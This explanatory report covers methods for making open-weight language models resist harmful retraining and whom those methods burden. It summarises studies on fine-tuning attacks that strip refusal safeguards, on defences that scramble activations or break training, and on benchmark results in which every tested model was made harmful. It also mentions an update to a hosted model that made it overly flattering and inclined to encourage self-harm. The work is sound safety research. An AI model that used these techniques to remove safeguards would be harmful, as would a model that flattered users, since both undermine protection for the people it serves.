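# Whether making open-weight AI models hard to retrain affects legitimate researchers and downstream users

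## What is an open-weight model, and who retrains one?

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Examples include Alibaba's Qwen, Meta's Llama and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Customers of ChatGPT and Claude, by contrast, send requests to a company's servers and never hold the model itself. People who download an open-weight model often train it further, perhaps to teach it a new language or the paperwork of one industry. They can also train away its safeguards. Some developers and researchers therefore want to release hardened models, which anyone could still download but which are trained so that unwanted retraining is slow, expensive or damaging to the model. Hardening may also obstruct people who have good reasons to retrain models or study their inner workings.

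### Weights, training and adapters

A language model turns text into numbers and puts them through a long series of multiplications and additions. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. A small model has a few hundred million weights, and the largest have more than a trillion. The weights stay the same from one question to the next, but the intermediate results, called activations, change with the text.

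Developers set a model's weights by pretraining. The model predicts the next fragment of text across trillions of fragments, and after each batch a training program adjusts the weights to improve the predictions slightly. Most of a model's knowledge comes from this stage. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on new data, to change its knowledge or behavior. Developers do some of it before release, which is how most chat models get a refusal safeguard. This is training that makes a model decline harmful requests but leaves in place the knowledge it would need to answer them.

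Fine-tuning every weight of a large model takes a lot of expensive hardware. Low-rank adapters, which Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021, avoid this by training a small add-on. For a table of model weights W with *d* rows and *k* columns, the method freezes W and trains two thin tables, B (*d* rows, *r* columns) and A (*r* rows, *k* columns), then runs the model with W + BA in place of W. If *d* and *k* are both 4,096 and *r* is 8, W holds about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together hold 65,536, or 0.4% as many. A student or an attacker can train an adapter for a modest model on one good graphics card.

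### Open weights and open source

"Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open-source". The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, defines open-source AI as a system that people are free to use, study, modify and share. The developer must release the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. When the definition came out, BigDATAwire (2024) noted that it does not require developers to release the data themselves.

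Few developers go even that far. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds that none of the sixteen notable open releases it covers includes the data recipe the definition requires. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% of downloads in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

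People who have only the weights must modify them to change the model, and hardening makes this difficult. Someone with the data recipe, the code and a great deal of money could instead train the model again and leave out whatever they disliked.

### Why a hosted model's protections do not carry over

When a company hosts a model, every request passes through its machines, so it can screen requests and responses, check who its customers are, and close the accounts of those who misuse the service. These safeguards are not part of the model's weights. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, point out that a developer can ship filters alongside an open-weight model, but anyone with the model can easily disable them. A filter is a separate program, and the user can choose not to run it. The developer also can't monitor requests,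 because the model runs on someone else's computer.

A release is also permanent. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators found the new version excessively flattering and inclined to encourage self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. If a similar fault turned up there, OpenAI could take down the download page, and every existing copy would go on working. (Washington debated a ban in 2026 and declined it, according to Mozilla.)

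The only remaining protection is what the developer can build into the weights, either by keeping dangerous material out of pretraining or by further training that makes the model resist change. Ordinary refusal safeguards are also in the weights, but they are fragile. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards, and that modified open-weight image models are now the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. They think enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, so the realistic aim is to make harmful retraining sufficiently difficult.

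### How many altered models exist

Hugging Face had more than 3 million public models at the end of November 2026. Many are derivatives, which are models made from other models. A derivative may be a fine-tune, an adapter, a merger of several models, or a quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision so the model fits on a smaller machine.

Qwen is the most popular starting point, with over 170,000 derivatives according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news story on Hugging Face's autumn survey. Hugging Face's August report, quoted by Constellation Research, counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, with 180 to 210 new ones a day, and 82,506 derivatives of Google's models. The two Qwen counts are consistent, since fifteen weeks at that pace adds about 20,000. TNW's *Qwen is the world’s most downloaded open model* compares Alibaba's claim of more than 300,000 with the August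 count, which is about half as large. The lower figure is safer to use because it counts models on a public site.

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) uses a stricter count, which excludes re-uploads in formats meant for running models locally and anything with five or fewer downloads. By that count, Qwen was the parent of 69% of new derivatives in February 2026. If Alibaba, which develops Qwen, made its models hard to retrain, most people who publish derivatives would notice, whereas hardly anyone would if only a small laboratory did so.

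These numbers overstate how much retraining takes place, because some derivatives are only quantizations, which teach a model nothing new. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the family tree of IBM's Granite 3.1 and found 146 derivatives over five generations. Of the eighteen made directly from IBM's original, five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantizations. Most models on the site are also barely used. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*, a Chinese business-news article on the August report, 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads.

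But public counts barely capture private work. Lambert and Brand acknowledge that a company that downloads a model once, fine-tunes it and runs it on its own machines for years may count as a single download. Automated software tests, meanwhile, inflate download totals by fetching the same files repeatedly. TNW reports 2,045 million Qwen downloads in 2026 up to the August count, which should not be read as two billion uses. There are hundreds of thousands of public derivatives, but the number of private ones is unknown.

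People who don't alter models themselves also use altered ones. Hugging Face (2026) reports that independent developers' share of downloads rose from 17% before 2022 to 39% in 2025, and that many of these developers adapt, compress and redistribute other people's models. A downstream user (anyone who builds on, adapts or runs a model that someone else released) may be using a model that has been altered several times since the original developer released it.

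### Who alters models, and what each group needs

The jobs below are illustrations, one for each group with a legitimate reason to get inside a model.

| Group | One job | Reading or changing the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability researchers, who study how models work inside | Find the activation pattern that appears when a model gives in to a user's wrong hint, then suppress it and see whether the answer changes | Reading only, but the researcher edits activations while the model runs |
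| Academics | Train an adapter on a few thousand sentences of a minority language and measure what the model gains and forgets | Changing, on a small budget |
| Companies | Train a model on an insurer's old claims so that it sorts new ones into the firm's own categories | Changing |
| People correcting faults | Retrain a clinic's model that keeps repeating a withdrawn guideline | Changing, usually in one narrow place |
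| Safety testers | Try to remove a model's refusal safeguard and record how much effort it takes | Changing, much as an attacker would |

Interpretability researchers need white-box access, which means access to a model's weights and internal activations as well as its answers, and open release provides it. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 enabled independent safety research on a model near the frontier. Interpretability researchers do not change the stored weights, but hardening against fine-tuning may still affect them, because they edit activations to test their explanations and some safeguards are meant to withstand those edits too.

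Money limits which models academics can retrain. Models under 10 billion parameters are the ones a university group can afford to retrain, and they account for about three quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. Even hardening that only doubled the cost of fine-tuning might end a student's project, though it would be a nuisance to a large company.

Companies and public bodies mostly retrain general models to do specific work. Hugging Face describes governments that use open weights to fine-tune systems on local data under their own laws, and notes that the start-up Thinking Machines built its fine-tuning service, Tinker, entirely on open-weight models. Some organizations need models that vendors are unlikely to build. Mozilla gives the example of a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds its own speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial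 market.

When OpenAI withdrew its GPT-4o update, it fixed the problem for every customer at once. No one can recall every copy of an open-weight model, so whoever runs a copy has to obtain a corrected version or make one. The Open Source Initiative already complains, in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, that without the materials for meaningful modification, downstream users may be unable to fully audit, adapt or secure their systems. Making models hard to retrain could add to that difficulty.

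Safety testers deliberately attempt the tampering that hardening is meant to prevent, to see which safeguards hold. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and Tseng, 2026), for example, tested 21 open-weight models against nine kinds of tampering. A model that resists is a welcome result for these testers. But if resistance makes the test too expensive to finish, they learn only that a small budget was not enough to break the safeguards.

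### One training run, two purposes

Suppose a vaccine laboratory fine-tunes a model on a large collection of virology papers, so that it can help staff follow research on how viruses change. An attacker fine-tunes the same model on the same papers. In its simplest form, each step of training is

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ, D)

where θ stands for the weights, D for the text, L for how badly the model predicts that text, and η for the size of the step. The symbol ∇L is the direction in which the error grows fastest, so the step moves the weights the opposite way. No term in the formula stands for the person running the training or for what they intend. With the same settings, the laboratory and the attacker end up with the same model.

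Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives changes to a model's weights or internal activations. Hossain and colleagues are right to include accidental changes as well as intentional ones, because benign fine-tuning, which serves a legitimate purpose and isn't meant to remove safeguards, can still bring out harmful behaviour. An insurer might weaken its model's refusals by fine-tuning it and not know, so some downstream users would benefit from tamper resistance.

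Selectivity is how well hardening blocks harmful retraining while leaving benign fine-tuning unaffected. If hardening made harmful retraining a hundred times more expensive and the insurer's fine-tuning 10% more expensive, it would be highly selective. If it made both a hundred times more expensive, it would in effect stop everyone from retraining the model.

Hardening could in principle block retraining on virology while allowing retraining on insurance claims, because the texts differ. But if a vaccine laboratory and an attacker retrain the model on the same text in the same way, either both will succeed or both will fail, unless someone outside the model decides who gets which version.

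### MMLU and WMDP

Researchers mostly use two multiple-choice tests to measure what a model knows before and after hardening. One is MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2020. It has roughly 14,000 test questions in 57 subjects, from law to college mathematics. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing scores about 25%. Researchers use MMLU to check whether a safeguard has damaged a model's general knowledge.

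Nathaniel Li and colleagues released WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, in 2024. It has more than 3,600 questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, also with four options each. Publishing a test of real weapons knowledge would be dangerous, so the questions cover closely related material as a proxy. A high score does not show that a model could help someone build a weapon. A score near 25% suggests that the model lacks much of the background knowledge or has it but isn't using it in its answers. To find out which, researchers retrain the model and test it again. If the score climbs back quickly, the safeguard had low tamper resistance.

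A developer would like a model's WMDP score to fall to about 25% and its MMLU score to stay the same. MMLU's 57 subjects include virology and computer security, which overlap somewhat with WMDP, so a small drop in those subjects may mean the safeguard is working as intended. The larger problem is that MMLU measures a model's knowledge at release. A hardened model could keep its full MMLU score and still be impossible to fine-tune on insurance claims, so measuring selectivity requires fine-tuning the model on ordinary work.

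## How can a model be made hard to retrain?

In the training formula θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ, D), whoever downloads a released model chooses the text D, the step size η and the number of steps. The developer controls only the starting weights θ. Hardening therefore means finding weights that let the model answer questions as well as usual but make unwanted training go badly. How a method disrupts training largely determines which honest users it would hinder. Leaving dangerous material out of pretraining is a different kind of measure because it doesn't interfere with later training.

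### Training against a simulated attacker

Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Destructing Models*, wanted a model that would give an attacker no head start. A pretrained model is valuable because it can learn a new task from a few examples, whereas a model with random weights usually needs many more. They defined the head start on a task with *n* examples as

head start = (best score after adapting the pretrained model) − (best score after adapting a random model)

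and tried to bring it down to zero or below for the harmful task. An attacker might then just as well start from scratch.

The algorithm uses meta-learning, which means training a model for how it will respond to further training. In the inner loop, a simulated attacker fine-tunes a copy of the model on the harmful task for several steps. The outer loop measures how well the attacked copy performs that task, then adjusts the original weights so that the next attacked copy will perform it worse. The same adjustment also trains the original model on a task the developer wants to keep, because otherwise the easiest way to make the attack fail would be to make the model useless.

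Henderson and colleagues tried this on BERT-tiny, a very small language model, using professional biographies. They wanted the model to remain good at identifying a person's profession but be hard to train to identify the person's gender. They replaced every pronoun with "they" or "their", since otherwise even a random model could learn gender from ten examples. After hardening, an attacker who tried 50 combinations of training settings did about as well as when starting from random weights. Hardening had no visible effect without the inner loop's simulated steps, but 16 of them were enough to bring the attacker close to the random baseline, even though the attacker could train for up to 1,000 steps.

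The paper treats gender identification as harmful because a government could use similar tools to pick out minorities. But an auditor checking whether hiring software treats women differently might need the same classifier, and the model would be as useless to the auditor as to the government. The effect on other users is less clear. The experiment preserved the model's usefulness for one named task, and Henderson and colleagues left for future work whether such a model could still be fine-tuned for tasks the developer had not thought of.

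### TAR

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) applied the nested loops to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter chat model from Meta. Their method, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), has two phases.

The first phase installs an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't need to be tamper-resistant. To suppress hazardous knowledge, this phase uses a technique called random mapping. Each token (a word or fragment of a word) is assigned its own fixed random vectors. When the token appears in hazardous text, training aligns the model's activations with those vectors, layer by layer. The model also trains on harmless text at the same time so that it stays fluent. For a refusal safeguard, the first phase is standard refusal training.

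The second phase makes the safeguard harder to remove. For hazardous knowledge it repeats these steps 750 times:

1. Copy the current weights and simulate an attack on the copy, with 64 steps of fine-tuning on hazardous text.
2. At intervals along the simulated attack, test the attacked copy on a separate batch of hazardous text and calculate which change in the weights would make the attack less successful.
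3. Test the current, unattacked model on harmless text and calculate which change would preserve its abilities.
4. Add the two changes together, each multiplied by a fixed number, and apply the result to the weights from before the attack. Throw the attacked copy away.

Step 4 uses a shortcut. Step 2 calculates the best change for the attacked weights, and TAR applies that change to the original weights as though the attack had only shifted them by a fixed amount. An exact calculation would require tracing the effect of each original weight through all 64 steps, which takes far too much memory for a model this size.

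In symbols, TAR looks for the weights θ that minimise

λ_TR · E[ L_TR( attack(θ), D_TR ) ] + λ_retain · L_retain( θ, D_retain )

In this formula, attack(θ) is the weights after a simulated attack, and E is the average over many such attacks. L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when the attack has failed, as measured on the hazardous text D_TR. L_retain, the retain loss, is low when the model still works well on the harmless text D_retain. It adds the model's prediction error on that text to the squared distance between its current activations and those at the start of the second phase. The two λs weight these losses. Tamirisa and colleagues set the ratio of the tamper-resistance weight to the retain weight at 4 to 1 for biology and cybersecurity, 3 to 1 for chemistry, and 0.1 to 1 for refusals.

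TAR's retain loss applies to θ, the model as released, so it directly protects what the model can already do. The objective has no term for how well the model performs after someone fine-tunes it on harmless text, so if insurers can still teach it to sort claims, that is a side effect of the training.

#### Why TAR maximises entropy

Henderson and colleagues had reversed the sign of the attacker's loss, so that the defender tried to maximize the attacked copy's prediction error. Tamirisa and colleagues found that this can make the defender's own training diverge, because prediction error has no upper limit. They also found that the hardening raised the error sharply during the first few simulated steps, but the error was low again by the later ones, so an attacker would only have had to keep training.

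For hazardous knowledge, TAR instead maximises the attacked copy's entropy, which measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the probability of token *i*. Entropy is zero when the model is certain of the next token. It is highest when every token is equally likely, and the maximum is the logarithm of the number of tokens. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so its maximum is about 11.8. At the maximum, the model gives the correct token a probability of one in 128,000, whichever token that happens to be, and its prediction error is also about 11.8. The attacker wants to lower that error and can't do so while the entropy stays at its maximum.

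TAR measures entropy at points throughout the simulated attack, so the error has to stay high the whole time, not just at the beginning. In one test on biology text, entropy stayed near its maximum for roughly the first 200 steps of an attack, about three times the length of the longest attack used in training. The refusal version uses a different loss, which rewards the attacked copy for still favoring a refusal over a harmful answer.

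#### Who would run into TAR

The vaccine laboratory from the previous section would be blocked by design, because its virology papers resemble an attacker's training text. TAR could also harm users who include hazardous text unintentionally, because the model's general abilities fall when TAR keeps hazardous knowledge from coming back. Tamirisa and colleagues accept this for attackers, but warn that honest users must keep hazardous text out of their training data or risk ending up with a poor model. A hospital fine-tuning on twenty years of clinical notes may not know how much of that text is similar enough to hazardous material to cause this. Users whose data is clearly unrelated should be better off, and in a small test the hardened models did improve at economics after training on economics text.

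TAR is also expensive to apply, because every update needs a new simulated attack. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces a cheaper relative, PATCHER. It simulates one long attack, records the total change in the weights as δ, and reuses δ for many updates. The defender minimises

α · L(θ + δ, D_safe) + (1 − α) · L(θ, D_safe)

where D_safe contains safe answers to harmful requests and α is between 0 and 1. The model learns to give the safe answer both with and without the attacker's change. Nothing in this objective rewards training for going badly, so I would expect PATCHER to get in the way of ordinary fine-tuning less than TAR does. It could still frustrate people who want to change the refusals themselves, such as a clinic whose model declines reasonable questions about overdoses.

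### Scrambling the activations that harmful text produces

Ordinary refusal training mostly leaves a model's harmful knowledge where it was, which is why a little fine-tuning brings it back. Rosati, Wehner and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Noising*, tried to remove the internal patterns that an attacker's training would build on. Their method minimises a loss with three parts:

L = L_harmless + α · L_noise − β · L_harmful

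L_harmless is the prediction error on harmless text, and keeping it low preserves the model's abilities. L_harmful is the prediction error on harmful text, which training increases because the term has a minus sign. L_noise measures how far the activations on harmful text are from random noise. Lowering it makes those activations more like noise, which carries no information about the text that produced them. The constants α and β set the balance between the terms.

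The noise term is there because a model can become bad at producing harmful text while its layers still hold all the information needed to produce it. When this happens, only the last few layers have changed, and an attacker can quickly change them back. Rosati and colleagues tested this by freezing some layers while they applied the defence. Their results suggest that the defence has to change the early layers to work. An attack raised the model's harmfulness score to 0.73 when the earliest layers had been frozen, but to only 0.08 when none had been.

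Rosati and colleagues also made legitimate fine-tuning part of their definition of success. Their trainability condition requires a defended model to reach about the same score on a harmless task as an undefended one, in about the same number of training steps. This is one half of selectivity. Neither TAR's objective nor the noising loss includes it, so Rosati and colleagues had to test for it afterwards. Their defended model passed on five tasks that involve turning structured data into sentences, which is very different from producing harmful content.

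Interpretability researchers have more reason to worry. They often use probes, which are simple classifiers that predict something about the input from a model's activations. Rosati and colleagues trained probes to tell harmful questions from harmless ones and found them significantly less accurate on the noised model. This suggests that the defence removed information, as intended. But it would also leave less information for someone studying how models represent dangerous requests, or building a monitor that detects them from activations.

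Circuit breaking scrambles activations in a more orderly way. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) used it as a comparison for its own method. Low-rank adapters at six layers of a model were trained to keep activations on harmless text unchanged and to turn activations on harmful text to a right angle from the original ones. For example, if a harmful sentence used to produce the activations (3, 0), it might now produce (0, 3), and any later computation that uses the first number gets zero.

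O'Brien and colleagues also combined circuit breaking with latent adversarial training, which alters a model's activations during training to bring out unwanted behaviour and teaches the model to behave well regardless. Interpretability researchers make similar edits to test their explanations. For example, a researcher who thinks a certain activation pattern causes a model to comply with harmful requests might add that pattern and see whether the model complies. If a model that has had latent adversarial training still refuses, the explanation may be wrong, or the safeguard may have cancelled out the edit. The researcher would need an unhardened copy of the model to find out which.

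### Models that fall apart when retrained

Henderson and colleagues' self-destructing models only stop being a useful starting point when someone retrains them; despite the name, they do not break. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, argue that earlier defences mostly raise the number of steps or examples an attacker needs, and that a determined attacker will supply them. They built models using a method called SEAM, which is supposed to make harmful training ruin the model for every purpose.

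Let g_a be the gradient (the ∇L of the training formula) on harmful text, and let g_b be the gradient on harmless text. An attacker's training step changes the weights by −ηg_a. For a small step, the effect on the model's harmless work is approximately

change in harmless error ≈ −η (g_a · g_b)

If the two gradients point roughly the same way, their product is positive and the attacker's step also improves the model's ordinary abilities. The harmless error rises with every step if they point in opposite directions, which makes the product negative. SEAM adds the cosine similarity of the two gradients to its training loss. This value ranges from 1 when they point the same way to −1 when they are opposed, so minimising it pushes the gradients towards opposite directions.

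Two more terms support this one. The first raises the model's error on harmful answers, so an attacker has to train the model for longer, which damages it more. The second trains the model to refuse, using refusals that GPT-4o wrote for about 4,000 harmful prompts. The main difficulty is computing the second derivatives needed to control a gradient's direction. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the full table of them would have about 49 quintillion entries. SEAM instead estimates what it needs from the difference between gradients calculated at slightly different weights. Hardening a model this way takes 500 training steps.

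Most honest users should still be able to fine-tune the model. When an insurer trains it on harmless text, the step is −ηg_b, and the *harmful* error also changes by −η(g_a · g_b). This change is positive when the gradients are opposed, so ordinary fine-tuning should push the model further from harmful answers without damaging its other abilities. Wang and colleagues designed SEAM to keep benign fine-tuning possible and report that it does. But the approximation holds only near the released weights, and long fine-tuning runs end up some distance away.

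SEAM is worse than the methods above for honest users whose data resembles an attacker's. A company that wants a model to detect abusive messages has to train it on abusive messages. With TAR or representation noising, the model would probably learn the job poorly, but with SEAM it might lose the ability to write a sentence. The company would get no warning, and a collapsed model looks much like the result of an ordinary mistake in the training settings. If a model collapses before its dangerous knowledge comes back, a safety tester also still doesn't know how much of that knowledge was there.

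### Making the learning rate impossible to set

Other methods interfere with the training process without changing the model's answers or knowledge. The largest safe value for the step size η in the training formula, also called the learning rate, depends on curvature, which is how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the weights move.

Take a model with one parameter, θ, whose loss is

L(θ) = ½cθ²

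The best value is θ = 0, and *c* is the curvature. The gradient is cθ, so a training step gives

θ_new = θ − ηcθ = (1 − ηc)θ

With a curvature of c = 1 and a learning rate of η = 0.5, each step halves the distance to the minimum. With c = 10 and the same learning rate, each step multiplies θ by −4, so θ lands on the other side of the minimum, four times further away, and keeps moving further away with each step. Training converges only if η is below 2/c, so with a curvature of 4 million the learning rate has to be below 0.0000005.

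A tiny learning rate could still train a single steep parameter, because the slope is large enough for each step to move it a useful distance. But a language model has billions of parameters, and people normally set one learning rate for all of them. Suppose a second parameter has a curvature of 1. At a learning rate of 0.00000025, which is ideal for the steep parameter, the second would need about 2.8 million steps to get halfway to its best value. It may never move, because computers store weights with limited precision and very small changes get lost. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, note that many language models stop learning at rates below about 0.000001, so if high curvature rules out every rate above that, no usable rate is left.

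Raising the curvature of the loss seems the most practical of three ways to slow retraining. The second is to start the model in a bad local minimum, a dip in the loss that training can't climb out of, but these are rare in large networks and very hard to find. The third is to start the model far from the attacker's goal, but pretrained models are already close to good solutions for most tasks, and attempts to move them further away have not worked well. Curvature, however, can be raised almost without limit, and theory gives a rough estimate of the effect. Even for the best method that uses only gradients, on a well-behaved problem, the number of training steps grows with the square root of the maximum curvature, so raising it 10,000-fold means about 100 times as many steps.

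#### How spectral deformation works

Rosati and colleagues raise curvature without changing the model's answers by storing the same calculation with different weight values. Suppose part of a model multiplies its input *x* by 3 using two weights, *u* and *v*, so that the output is u·v·x. The output is 3x whether the developer stores u = 1 and v = 3 or u = 2,000 and v = 0.0015. But if the loss is half the squared error in the output, its curvature with respect to *v* is u²x². When x = 1, the curvature is 1 with the first pair of weights and 4 million with the second.

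A real model has large tables of weights in place of *u* and *v*. Each table stretches its inputs by different amounts in different directions. These amounts are its singular values, and together they form the spectrum that gives the method its name. Rosati and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions on the surrounding layers, a large enough singular value in one table makes the whole model's curvature high. Their algorithm, SpecDef, picks a few layers, multiplies the largest singular values in each by a big number, and adds a compensating layer next to each one to keep the output the same. In most of their experiments they changed the top 25 singular values in five layers. The algorithm runs once before release, and took under 15 seconds on ten layers of a 20-billion-parameter model. With a multiplier of 10,000, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model retrained on hazardous biology text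 broke down at every learning rate they tried, usually within about ten steps.

#### Can the slowdown be confined to harmful data?

At present the method can't block harmful retraining while allowing legitimate retraining. Rosati and colleagues list as a limitation that it "prevents training on all distributions", which means on any kind of text, so training would break down in the same way for an insurer, a linguist and an attacker. In *Limits* they suggest using the method to prevent accidents, such as a user removing safeguards without meaning to, and they prove that an attacker who knows enough can restore fast training by accepting a larger model. The method therefore stops a student with one graphics card and no background in optimisation theory, but a well-funded expert can get around it by using a larger model.

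In the small example, the curvature u²x² depends on the text through *x*, which suggests a more selective method. If harmful text produced a strong signal through the inflated weight and insurance claims produced none, only harmful training would become unstable. Rosati and colleagues propose something like this as future work, by matching particular kinds of text to particular singular values. This would require finding directions inside the model that harmful text activates and ordinary text doesn't. Even if such directions exist, the vaccine laboratory would not benefit, since its text is the same as the attacker's.

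*Locking Open Weight Models with Spectral Deformation*, by Rosati, Dionicio and colleagues, describes a deliberately unselective lock, which should stop training from succeeding on any task. The paper compares it to digital rights management, the technology that restricts copying of films and music. *Secret Coordinates*, a course project by Choi at MIT, investigates ways of storing a model that would make editing easy for people who hold a secret key and hard for everyone else. So far Choi has proved a gap in difficulty for one type of edit in a two-layer linear model, which is far simpler than a chatbot. Access would depend on who holds the key, not on the texts used for training, so in principle the vaccine laboratory could retrain the model while the attacker could not.

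Spectral methods would also affect people who never train anything. A deformed model depends on very large and very small numbers cancelling exactly, and Rosati and colleagues report that simple quantization makes it useless. Most of the models made directly from IBM's Granite 3.1 were quantizations, which suggests that spectral methods would inconvenience more people who want to run a model on a small computer than people who want to retrain it. Interpretability researchers might hardly notice, because the deformed model computes the same function and has the same activations outside the altered layers.

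### Leaving the knowledge out

Pretraining data filtering comes before any of this. The developer removes dangerous material from the training text so that the model never learns it. O'Brien and colleagues filtered for knowledge related to biological weapons in two stages. In the first, a language model listed suspicious terms from about 24,000 documents on hazardous biology, and a simple search flagged every training document that contained at least two of those terms. More than 90% of documents passed without further checks. In the second, a small classifier read the flagged documents and decided which ones to remove. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model.

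They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using filters of different strengths. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the search had flagged, which was 8.42% of documents in the main part of training and 9.36% in a final part that used higher-quality text. When they applied the classifier to the final part, it removed 4.96%, so it would have kept nearly half of what the strong filter removed there, presumably including a good deal of ordinary biology.

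A filtered model trains like any other, with normal curvature, no conflicting gradients and no noise added to its activations. It is hard to retrain because an attacker has to supply the knowledge it lacks, and O'Brien and colleagues found that this took a lot of training. The vaccine laboratory would face the same task. It has an easier option, however, because the filtered models could still use dangerous information given to them in context, for instance through a search tool. A laboratory that wants help with particular papers could give the model those papers, as could an attacker who had them.

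Filtering doesn't guarantee slow relearning either, as Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) show in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* with another one-parameter model. Suppose the model's prediction is θ, the dangerous answer is 1, and the loss is ½(θ − 1)². A filtered model was never trained on the answer and starts at 0. An unfiltered model was trained on it once, which moved θ to 0.5, and then on ten harmless examples whose answer is 0. Each of these halved θ, so it is now about 0.0005. The answer can still be recovered from the exact value of θ, so in a strict sense the unfiltered model has kept the information. Yet an attacker whose steps each halve the distance to 1 needs practically the same number of steps from either starting point. How fast a model relearns depends on where it starts and on the shape of the loss, and removing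 information does not determine either one. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues also experimented on O'Brien and colleagues' models and found that the filtered model's advantage could disappear, or even reverse, when they stored the same function differently.

Most companies and academics would lose little from filtering training data, because their subjects are unrelated to the removed material. The people who lose most work in or close to the filtered field, because they get a model with less knowledge of their subject. That knowledge is hard for them to restore without the missing text and the money to train on it. Interpretability researchers may even benefit, because O'Brien and colleagues released filtered and unfiltered versions of the same model, which researchers can compare to see what a known set of documents contributed.

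### What each method changes and whom it could burden

The burdens in this table are the ones each mechanism would lead one to expect.

| Method | What it changes | Intended to affect only harmful data? | Whom it could burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial meta-learning (TAR, PATCHER) | The starting weights, so that simulated attacks fail | Yes | People who retrain on text close to the blocked subject, including those who don't know they have any; people who want to correct excessive refusals |
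| Scrambled representations (representation noising, circuit breaking) | The activations that harmful text produces | Yes | Interpretability researchers who use probes or edit activations; developers of monitors for harmful requests |
| Self-destructing designs (SEAM) | The directions of the harmful and harmless gradients, so that harmful training damages everything | Yes | Companies that train on abusive text in order to detect it; safety testers, whose test may destroy the model |
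| Spectral and curvature methods (SpecDef) | How the weights store the same function | No | Everyone who fine-tunes, especially those with little money or expertise; people who quantize models for small computers |
| Pretraining data filtering | What the model knows | Yes, but filters also remove some ordinary text | Biologists and others who work in or near the filtered field |

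## How much misuse does this prevent?

Hardening prevents misuse only when the attacker can't undo it and has no suitable alternative model. Researchers have weakened the refusal safeguards of every model in the main comparative test, including the hardened ones. Pretraining data filtering lasts longer, though reversing it seems to cost less than $100 in computing on the models tested so far. Even a safeguard that held perfectly would prevent little misuse if people could download a similar model without one.

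### TamperBench

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it themselves, choosing their own attacks and measures, so their results are hard to compare. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to run the same tests on many models. They tested 21 models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five are hardened versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, including one that uses TAR and one that uses circuit breaking. For these five, they used the weights released by each defence's developers, so a faulty reconstruction can't explain a poor result.

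Of the nine kinds of tampering, two are benign fine-tuning, six train the model on harmful material, and one alters the activations without changing the weights. For every pairing of model and attack, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the one that made the model most harmful.

They measured harm with StrongREJECT, an automated grader that scores each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing its answer is. A result counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Without that rule, the search for the highest harmfulness score can produce a model too damaged to be much help to a criminal. Qwen3-8B, for instance, fell from 59% to 18% on MMLU-Pro when the attack was run without this limit.

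All 21 models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. The unhardened models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached between 0.86 and 0.90, and most of the hardened ones did no better. A model defended with CRL, an extension of circuit breaking, reached 0.87, compared with 0.88 for the same model without CRL. TAR lowered the worst score by 0.12, but the TAR model had lost much of its general ability before any attack.

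Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to each of three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks. The defences did better against a much weaker attack, which allowed at most 64 training steps on data that was only 2% harmful. This attack raised Qwen3-8B's harmfulness score to 0.56, but only to 0.07 after the researchers tuned a defence called Booster against it. Booster helped Llama-3-8B less, lowering its score from 0.56 to 0.41. A full-strength attack still raised the score of every model in this experiment to 0.82 or higher.

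Existing defences may therefore be more useful against accidents than against attackers. For example, after benign fine-tuning, the model defended with CRL had an average harmfulness score of 0.26, compared with 0.35 for the undefended one. That difference would help an insurer who unknowingly weakens a model's refusals, but it would matter little to someone trying to remove them.

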